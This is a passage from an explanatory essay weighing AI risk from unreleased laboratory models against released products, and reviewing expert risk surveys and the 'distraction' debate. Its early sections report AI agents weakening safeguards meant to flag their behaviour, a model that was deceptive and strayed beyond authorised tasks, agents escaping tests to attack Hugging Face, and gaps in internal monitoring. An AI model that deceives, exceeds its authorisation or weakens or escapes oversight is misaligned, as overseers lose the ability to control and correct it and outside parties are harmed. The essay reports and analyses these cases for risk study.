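There is some evidence about motive as well. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

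If safety tests before release work, the public gets the better-behaved models and the worse ones stay in the laboratory, so the average laboratory model will be more dangerous than the average product. GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a company can detect a badly behaved model and cancel its planned release as a result. But a company can run these tests only after it has built the model, and staff may already be using it by then.

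EconoTimes reports a case closer to the scheming scenario, in which two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The agents may not have been scheming. An agent trying to make a program run may remove whatever gets in its way, as a hurried engineer might. The result could be equally harmful, though, because weakened safeguards are less likely to catch the next problem, whatever the agent's motive.

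The attack on Hugging Face in July shows that AI in the laboratory also has the opportunity to cause harm. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left off the safeguards it puts on its products, and that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

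The state still has to prove its case, but OpenAI has confirmed parts of the story. OpenAI found in its own investigation that it had missed several warning signs in the weeks before its agents broke out (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). It also says that agents compromised its research infrastructure. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

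After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. In August it found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted the model to more secure computers. In the following week, researchers used 59 per cent less computing power on Astra-class models, but they moved about 85 per cent of the difference to other models. Restricting the most dangerous model therefore made it safer to work with but hardly reduced the total amount of training and experimentation.

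None of these incidents caused harm close to a catastrophic scale. They also don't show whether a laboratory model is more likely to misbehave than a released one, because nobody has published how many test runs the 80 failures came from, or a similar count for products. They do show that an AI company has already met the conditions in the scheming scenario by running agents with broad access, fewer safeguards than its products and incomplete monitoring, all at the same time.

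### Fifteen weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

A dangerous AI ability can stay inside a company for weeks, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure software.

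On 9 June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The public got this comparable model nine weeks after the restricted release and 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using theirs.

For the first six of those weeks, a dishonest employee with access could have attacked software whose makers did not know such a tool existed. This supports the visibility claim, since the hazard was high and nobody outside could prepare for it. During the next nine weeks, the delay probably made people safer, because defenders had time to repair flaws before millions of strangers could look for them.

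The episode also shows that withholding a model may gain a company little time. In April Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but by June customers could buy a similar model. If most dangerous abilities spread this quickly, laboratories will have each one only a few months before the public does.

### Biological design models

Universities cannot afford to train the largest language models, but they can build biological design models, which learn mainly from data about genes and proteins. Researchers use these models for tasks such as predicting a protein's shape or proposing new proteins that might work as medicines. Companies build some of these models, including Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, but the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design led the development of RFdiffusion. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California,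 built Evo 2 with the chipmaker Nvidia and researchers from Stanford and two campuses of the University of California.

Very few of these models have safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 per cent had any. It also reports that assessors judged 23 per cent of the best-performing tools to have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 per cent of those, or about one in seven of the best-performing tools, are fully open source.

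High potential for misuse is a judgement about what a tool might contribute, not about how likely an attack is. Most of the tools are hard to use without training in biology, and turning a design into a working organism is still difficult, as the trial with novices suggests. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used related models to design working viruses that infect only bacteria. This shows that experts with a good laboratory can turn such designs into working viruses, but it is much weaker evidence of what a terrorist could do.

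Some developers have taken precautions. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. This probably makes the model less useful to an attacker, but anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so the protection may not last.

The visibility claim fits this research poorly. Few people outside biology have heard of university-built biology models, so they are less visible than ChatGPT, but they are dangerous mainly because they are open. While a model exists only in a university laboratory, the people who can use it are mostly experts with no wish to hurt anyone. The danger grows when researchers publish it, so keeping some of these models in the laboratory would make them safer.

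### What release adds

Release can greatly affect risk because risk depends on exposure as well as hazard and vulnerability. A company usually lowers the hazard before release by adding safeguards, but release increases exposure enormously. More than a billion people use AI, while the largest AI companies employ thousands.

Suppose that one person in a million would use AI to attempt mass murder if they could, that 2,000 employees can use an internal model, and that a billion people can use the released version. On average, there would be 0.002 such people among the staff and 1,000 among the public. If the safeguards stopped 99.9 per cent of those 1,000, one would still get through, which is 500 times as many as in the laboratory. For the two risks to be equal, the internal model would have to be 500 times as dangerous when used by such a person.

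This calculation assumes employees are like everyone else. Delaney and colleagues treat insiders as one of the two main threats because foreign governments and criminals have good reason to recruit them. If one of the 2,000 employees were working for such a group, the numbers in the example would be equal. But a spy would probably prefer to steal the model, and Delaney and colleagues think stealing an unreleased model is no easier than stealing one on sale. In either case, the thief has to get into the company's computers.

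Publishing a model's weights is the most extreme form of exposure. If a company discovers that a hosted model is dangerous, it can restrict or withdraw it the same day. Once it has published the weights, people all over the world have copies they can pass on, and the company can no longer reduce the exposure. The same would be true if a thief published a stolen model.

Releasing a model can both increase and reduce vulnerability. Organisations come to rely on it, so its failures do more damage. But defenders can study it, learn how attackers use it and repair the weaknesses it finds, and outsiders discover many of its faults. A released model may therefore become safer over time, provided no catastrophe happens first.

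Exposure to loss of control is better measured by what an AI system can access than by how many people use it. A single agent that can change a company's training code could influence every model the company builds afterwards, while a chatbot with a billion users but no permission to act can access very little. By this measure, an internal system may create more exposure than a public product.

### Which dangers peak before release, and which after

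A model in the laboratory is thus more dangerous in some ways and less dangerous in others.

| Danger | When it peaks | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sabotages research or the training of later models | Before release and during later internal use | It can reach code, training runs and monitoring |
| An agent escapes from a test | Before release | Developers test it with safeguards off |
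| A company gains power in secret | Before release | Nobody outside can use, study or match the system |
| Someone steals a model | From the end of training until equally good models are widely available | The thief gains an ability that others lack |
| Criminals or terrorists use a language model | After release, especially with open weights | Far more people can use it |
| An attacker uses a biological design model | After publication | Most have no safeguards, and many are free to download |
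| AI weakens trust, institutions or the job market | Long after release | The harm depends on widespread use |

The length of each stage matters too. If a model spends six weeks in internal use and then two years on sale, a week in the laboratory would have to be about 17 times as dangerous as a week on sale for the two stages to carry the same total risk. That seems very unlikely for a cyberattack by criminals but quite possible for sabotage of the next model, especially since the company will go on using the current one internally throughout those two years.

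The visibility claim is therefore strongest at the existential threshold. Both scenarios in *AI Behind Closed Doors* develop mainly inside a company and threaten people's control over their future. At California's legal threshold, where an attack that killed 51 people would count, widely available models are probably more dangerous. At the threshold of 10 million deaths, the answer depends on whether one expects an attacker or the AI itself to cause the disaster.

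More of the risk could shift to the laboratory if companies kept their best models in-house for longer. Stix and colleagues expect companies to have a good commercial reason to do so, because a model that speeds up AI research would be worth more as a secret advantage than as a product that rivals could buy. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, has planned to work this way from the start. It announced that it would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and if it keeps to that plan, every system it builds on the way will stay in the laboratory.

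## How do experts rate the two kinds of risk?

The values of q, c and d in the earlier comparison were invented. Surveys might supply better ones, because researchers have asked hundreds of experts how likely AI is to cause various disasters. But they have rarely asked which AI systems would be responsible.

### Eighteen risks from bias to extinction

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct comparison so far of ordinary and extreme harms. In October 2023, 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters assessed 18 risks, including biased decisions, loss of privacy, a financial meltdown, terrorist attacks and human extinction. They gave each risk a likelihood from 0 to 100 per cent, then rated its impact on a sliding scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". For extinction, they estimated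 the likelihood that "in the next decade or two AI leads to human extinction".

Experts and voters ranked the risks similarly. Both thought existential risks were far less likely than economic harms or loss of privacy, but far worse if they happened. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that governments should balance their efforts across every class of risk, and that this effectively makes the debate between near-term and long-term risks moot.

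The ratings cannot support that conclusion, partly because of the impact scale. Its five labels were evenly spaced, so extinction could score at most a third more than a harm rated "major". Suppose an expert rates a financial meltdown at 40 per cent for likelihood and 75 out of 100 for impact, and extinction at 5 per cent and 100. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives 30 for the meltdown and 5 for extinction. But a 5 per cent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, which no financial meltdown is likely to match.

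The survey also did not compare present-day AI with future AI. Respondents read at the start that the questions concerned "next-generation AI technology that is much more capable than current AI technology", so even their ratings for biased hiring were about future systems. The results show that experts expect the worst harms to be the least likely, but not whether they expect present-day or future systems to cause them.

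### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer to comparing systems. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to consider two versions of 2030. In the slow version, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid version, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, which would easily meet Karnofsky's condition about jobs.

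The panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, a threshold much higher than 10 million deaths. It also predicted the cybercrime losses that people would report to the FBI. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
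| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Cybercrime losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.5 |

Rapid AI progress raises the expected losses from cybercrime by about half, but it makes a catastrophe by 2030 more than 12 times as likely. The most extreme harms depend most on how capable AI becomes, as the magnitude claim predicts.

We can use the 2030 figures to estimate how the risk divides. Suppose that the slow-progress risk of 0.08 per cent exists in any case, that rapid progress adds the other 0.92 points, and that nothing happens in between. If q is the chance of rapid progress, then:

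risk by 2030 = 0.08% + 0.92% × q

Rapid progress accounts for most of this risk if q is more than about 9 per cent, and for about 70 per cent of it if q is 20 per cent. The calculation is rough because it combines the medians of different questions. The slow scenario may also describe systems weaker than those already on sale. For example, an AI agent that breaks into a company network unaided is more than an assistant. The later figures are even harder to divide between the two kinds of risk, because slow progress until 2030 does not rule out transformative AI in 2045.

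The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause a smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors in systems that run critical infrastructure, neither of which requires transformative AI.

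The institute also reports that the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30 per cent if it is slow. These figures are AI's share of the risk from every cause, including nuclear war and natural pandemics. They don't measure how much of the risk from AI comes from transformative systems.

### Why some estimates for 2030 exceed 20 per cent

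Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures for the same period in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part, each rating only the risks they knew about.

If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts' average estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 were 21.5 per cent from dangerous AI capabilities, 21 per cent from weapons and cyberattacks, 18 per cent from AI concentrating power in a few hands, and about 17 per cent from misalignment. With pragmatic precautions, the first two estimates each fell to 12 per cent and misalignment fell to 9 per cent. None of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent, even those that seem unlikely to kill large numbers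 of people.

The low threshold explains much of the difference from the institute's panel. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent harm to rights or democracy. Respondents judged harm over five years, so they may have added up many small losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. Five such years would exceed $100 billion, although AI played a part in only some of those crimes.

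Saeri and colleagues warn that the categories overlap, so the figures also should not be combined. One AI-designed virus, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85 per cent, which the experts never suggested.

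The study is useful for its ranking. When the experts named their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks were also the most common choice, named by 26.8 per cent. Attackers can already use AI for both. However, the experts were forecasting five years of progress, and nobody asked them how much of the danger would remain if AI stopped improving.

### How likely is extinction?

In 2022 the institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. The AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent, which Saeri and colleagues report as the tournament's estimate. Superforecasters put it about ten times lower, but they gave a higher estimate than the AI experts for events that kill 50 people. This suggests that they doubt the harm will become so extreme, rather than simply thinking AI is safer.

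In a larger survey in 2023, AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered that version of the question, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

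Both exercises are old for a field that changes this fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found in spring 2026 that, within nine months, experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

### What the experts disagree about

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Five of the statements are the most relevant to comparing risk from future systems with risk from AI already in use.

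| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 |
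| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 |

Field found two clusters of experts. One sees AI as a tool that its users can control, and the other sees advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control. On average, safety researchers and academics differed most on whether people could switch off an advanced AI, one of the checkpoints that might stop a dangerous system. They were close on whether it would want to preserve itself, an example of instrumental convergence.

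Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term, and the least concerned people tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests that better explanations would help. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about the danger. The comparison included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

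The survey also shows why a person's level of concern is a poor guide to how large they think the risk is. 77 per cent of respondents thought researchers should be concerned and 43 per cent thought people overstated the risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### The estimates of September 2026

Individual estimates reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

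Hubinger also compared the risk from present models with the risk from later systems, which few surveys do. Manx Radio reported that he wrote that "the risk from present models is low" and that he feared a superintelligence arising from AI that builds smarter versions of itself. He did not put a number on "low", but if present models accounted for one of the 10 percentage points, later systems would account for nine-tenths of the risk.

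His estimate is far above the median of the institute's panel. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, and extinction is a much more extreme outcome.

Other well-known estimates refer to different events, so they are hard to compare and their average would have no clear meaning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given extinction a 10 to 20 per cent chance. Dario Amodei gives a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

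Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). Senior staff see unreleased models, so their concern could reflect evidence that outsiders lack. But people who fear AI may also choose to work on its safety and rise within a company that values such work. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the companies' stock market debuts (PinkNews, *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Coxon denied this and said that senior people voiced more fear in private than in public.

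### The fear that AI leaders share in private

Journalists for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* asked almost every prominent AI developer they met which risk worried them most. In private, nearly all named an engineered pathogen that spreads too quickly and quietly to stop, rather than superintelligence. Axios calls this scenario plausible but not likely.

The feared misuse does not require transformative AI, because a model could help with one difficult step and a human attacker could do the rest. If the developers are right, a system that left the economy largely unchanged could lead to a catastrophe that killed many millions. That is evidence against the magnitude claim at the threshold of 10 million deaths, though the trial with novices suggests that 2025 models gave untrained attackers little help in the laboratory.

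The journalists did not publish a count or ask for probabilities, and what people worry about most may not be what they think is most likely. The journalists also did not ask whether the leaders had today's models in mind. The attack that Axios describes uses swarms of agents that work like hundreds of excellent scientists, which sounds more like a system from the next few years. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, also expects more danger from people who misuse AI than from AI acting on its own. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's view, this does not settle which systems carry most of the risk.

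### Who answers, and what they are asked

Most experts don't respond to surveys. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 experts, and 118 (1.5 per cent) completed the survey. About 10 per cent of those Field contacted replied. If a fifth of all AI researchers were very worried, and they were three times as likely to respond as the rest, they would make up 43 per cent of the sample.

In an extreme example, audience members at a Harvard University debate answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey before the debate began. Their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, about three times that of the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* points out that they had chosen to attend, that the wording differed slightly and that more than two years had passed since the survey, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

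Wording affects answers even when the same people could have received either version. The 2023 survey asked about extinction in several ways, and depending on the version, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome that bad, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring as another problem, meaning that people's answers stay close to the first number they see. The sliders that Gruetzemacher and colleagues used all started at zero.

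The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. Their record therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk, although one is ten times lower than the other. Even if one group had been more accurate, skill at predicting the next three years might not carry over to an unprecedented event.

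Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public takes a senior scientist's "10 per cent" as an expert measurement, although no field has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI. Hinton himself has called such numbers a wild guess. Gold is right that the estimates are imprecise, but people still have to judge how large the risk is, and words are even less precise than numbers. A "low" risk could mean one in ten or one in a million.

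Agreement between estimates does not make them more reliable. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 language models, and the middle 90 per cent of the estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. But the models learned from much of the same human writing, so their estimates are far from independent.

How one expert's answers compare with each other is probably more informative than the answers themselves. An expert who exaggerates every risk threefold will still give the right ratio between the risks from slow and rapid progress. The ratio will be wrong only if the expert exaggerates one risk more than the other, which is possible because most of the frightening stories are about rapid progress.

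### A question that would separate the systems

A survey could test the magnitude and visibility claims directly with three questions:

1. What is the chance that, before the end of 2036, AI causes or helps to cause a disaster that kills more than 10 million people or does more than $10 trillion in damage within five years?
2. Suppose such a disaster happens. Divide 100 points among the six kinds of system below, according to how likely each is to have contributed most.
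3. What would your answer to question 1 be if nobody ever used a system more capable than the best on sale in December 2026?

The numbers in the grid are one imaginary expert's answer to question 2.

| Capability | Released to users | Used only by its developer |
|---|---|---|
| No greater than the best on sale in December 2026 | 15 | 2 |
| Greater, but not transformative | 18 | 10 |
| Transformative | 30 | 25 |

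This expert accepts the magnitude claim, because they give 55 of the 100 points to transformative systems. But they give only 37 points to systems that the public cannot use, so they expect most disasters to involve released AI. If their answer to question 1 was 4 per cent, transformative systems would account for 2.2 of those 4 percentage points.

Question 3 is included because several systems may contribute to one disaster. A respondent might give most of the points to transformative AI as the trigger, yet think present-day AI would have led to a similar disaster without it. Their answer to question 3 would then be nearly as high as their answer to question 1.

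Researchers could repeat the questions for disasters that kill 50 people and for existential catastrophes. They could also show the rows in reverse order to half of the respondents to see whether the layout affects the answers. Finally, they could ask respondents to forecast a few events, such as whether an AI-assisted cyberattack will kill more than 50 people by 2028, and later check whether the most accurate forecasters had divided the 100 points differently from everyone else.

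## Does fear of future AI draw attention from present harms?

Even a survey that precisely divided catastrophic risk between present and future AI would not settle what people should work on. Someone who believes most of the risk comes from future systems can still put present problems first, and someone who doesn't can still want more research on transformative AI because so few people study it.

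According to the distraction argument, talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from harms AI is causing now, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. That could be true even if a catastrophe is likely, just as a town in real danger of flooding could neglect its schools while it worried about the river.

How large the risk is and whether fear of it distracts from present harms are separate questions, though critics sometimes treat them as one. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that nobody had yet observed the sustained self-improvement or uncontrollable misalignment that predictions of extinction require, and that the existential-risk thesis is mainly an "ideological distraction". The evidence for the first claim ends in 2025, before OpenAI's agents escaped from testing. Even if that claim still held, it would not show that the thesis distracts anyone, because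 people can believe a false prediction without neglecting present harms.

### What the critics object to

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editorial objected that such talk encourages countries to race for better AI, which benefits technology companies and weakens calls for regulation. The editorial also objected that the talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru went further that year, calling such talk a diversion tactic by people investing heavily in AI companies.

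*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI. Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously, but object to the futurists' argument that extinction outweighs almost everything else because of the number of future people. They argue that such calculations give little weight to human rights because these are hard to express as numbers. They also think this reasoning suits AI companies, which can warn of extinction without hurting their business, because their profits are safe if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't.

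In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complains more about power than about attention. He argues that a decade of "doomer" talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors give them billions more whenever somebody says that AI will kill everyone.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in an interview that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that they were failing to discuss AI's effects on jobs, schools and health care (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). He wants policies that encourage employers to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. His argument assumes only that attention is scarce, and he makes no accusation about anyone's motives.

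### Testing the premises

Swoboda and colleagues restate the distraction argument as two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps AI companies frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

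The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry, and Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the worry attracted the investment. Marcus's claim has the same weakness. He would need to show that investment rose after warnings that did not coincide with impressive new products.

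AI executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Wealth and influence probably explain the executives' prominence better than talk of extinction does, since tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down.

There is little evidence on how companies frame the debate. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google's chief executive publicly called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024 and took the feature offline. But a company can apologise for one product and still prefer to talk about superintelligence. Their better argument is that warning of extinction would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since it makes voters and politicians more worried about AI. California's SB 53 and similar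 laws in New York and Illinois support this argument and are evidence against AlgorithmWatch's view that such warnings have no downside for companies.

Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That example is out of date, because he signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, a year later. Politicians now legislate about future dangers, so the question is whether this leads them to neglect present ones.

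Swoboda and colleagues doubt the second premise because attention to one risk can increase attention to others. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as worry about extinction spread. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, so they are not all neutral. The paper also makes the critics' case harder to prove by grouping four effects together, when showing one would be enough, provided that it uses up something scarce.

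### Do frightening headlines crowd out other worries?

The best test of the argument's claim about public attention is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would not differ between topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

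The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a change that was still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
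| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 per cent level, three or four of them would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, and the February group also became more worried about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it, and the 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from its figures runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, so a fall as large as May's looks unlikely. Every group in June rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

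This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss other dangers, at least not immediately. But people can rate every risk as high, while a legislature that spends a month on one bill cannot spend the same month on another. Comparing readers with a control group that read nothing also leaves out part of Mollick's complaint. On a front page, a story about extinction takes space from another story, perhaps one about schools. To measure that loss, a study would have to compare people who read about extinction with people who read the story it replaced.

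### Does the money go elsewhere?

Loi and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy complains that progressive campaigns on AI have less money than AI safety groups.

Other funders support work on AI's present effects. Ten philanthropies lead Humanity AI, an American initiative on education, work and the arts. TechRepublic's *Humanity AI Opens $10M Grant Call* (2026) puts the initiative at $500 million. In September, Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for $10 million in grants to projects led by communities that AI affects, such as workers, students and artists.

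The two large totals are not directly comparable, because they cover different periods and different numbers of funders. Neither shows that money was diverted from present harms, since that depends on what donors would have done otherwise. If a tenth of Open Philanthropy's $336 million would have gone to work on present harms, the loss to that work was about $34 million, equal to 7 per cent of Humanity AI's total. If half would have, the loss was $168 million, equal to about a third of that total. But a donor who cares mainly about extinction might have given the money to pandemic research instead, in which case work on present harms lost no funding.

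Future donations could be much larger. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic went public in November, the Associated Press reported. One per cent of $40 billion would be $400 million a year, more than the 2023 estimate for Open Philanthropy, so these new donors' choices may matter more than any diversion so far. Stan also points out that the budgets of people who scrutinise AI companies will increasingly depend on those companies' share prices. Groups that work on present harms would face the same conflict of interest if they took the money.

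### Experts and legislators

There is less evidence about whether fear of future AI diverts expertise from present harms. The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), defends attention to both kinds of risk and discusses a *Washington Post* article on how elite universities such as Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse". The article quoted critics who said that people worried about extinction obsess over one kind of catastrophe and exclude many others. But a student who chooses AI safety might otherwise have joined a bank or a software company. To show diversion, someone would have to count the researchers who left work on present harms or would otherwise have taken it up.

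Some expertise is useful against both present and future harms. A $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other organisation. People who had prepared for future systems could therefore help with a real incident, though their skills would be much less useful for proving that a hiring program discriminates against women.

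Loi and colleagues also worry about who advises politicians. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the funder had access, but not that the adviser or the senator neglected present harms.

Recent events suggest that officials can deal with future risks and present harms at the same time. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes one week in October when a federal body called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. The attorneys general relied on consumer protection law, so they did not have to wait for legislators to finish their work on catastrophic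 risk.

Opposition to regulation may hinder efforts against present and future harms more than competition between those efforts does. An editorial in The Nation describes an executive order by President Trump that lets the attorney general sue states over their AI laws, which threatens laws on both AI safety and consumer protection. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* blames government inaction on talk of AGI, which makes AGI seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse to ignore what current systems do. But it describes a race to build AGI, which governments join mostly for what they hope to gain. If the institute is right, the promise of future AI distracts governments at least as much as fear of it does.

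### Could the distraction run the other way?

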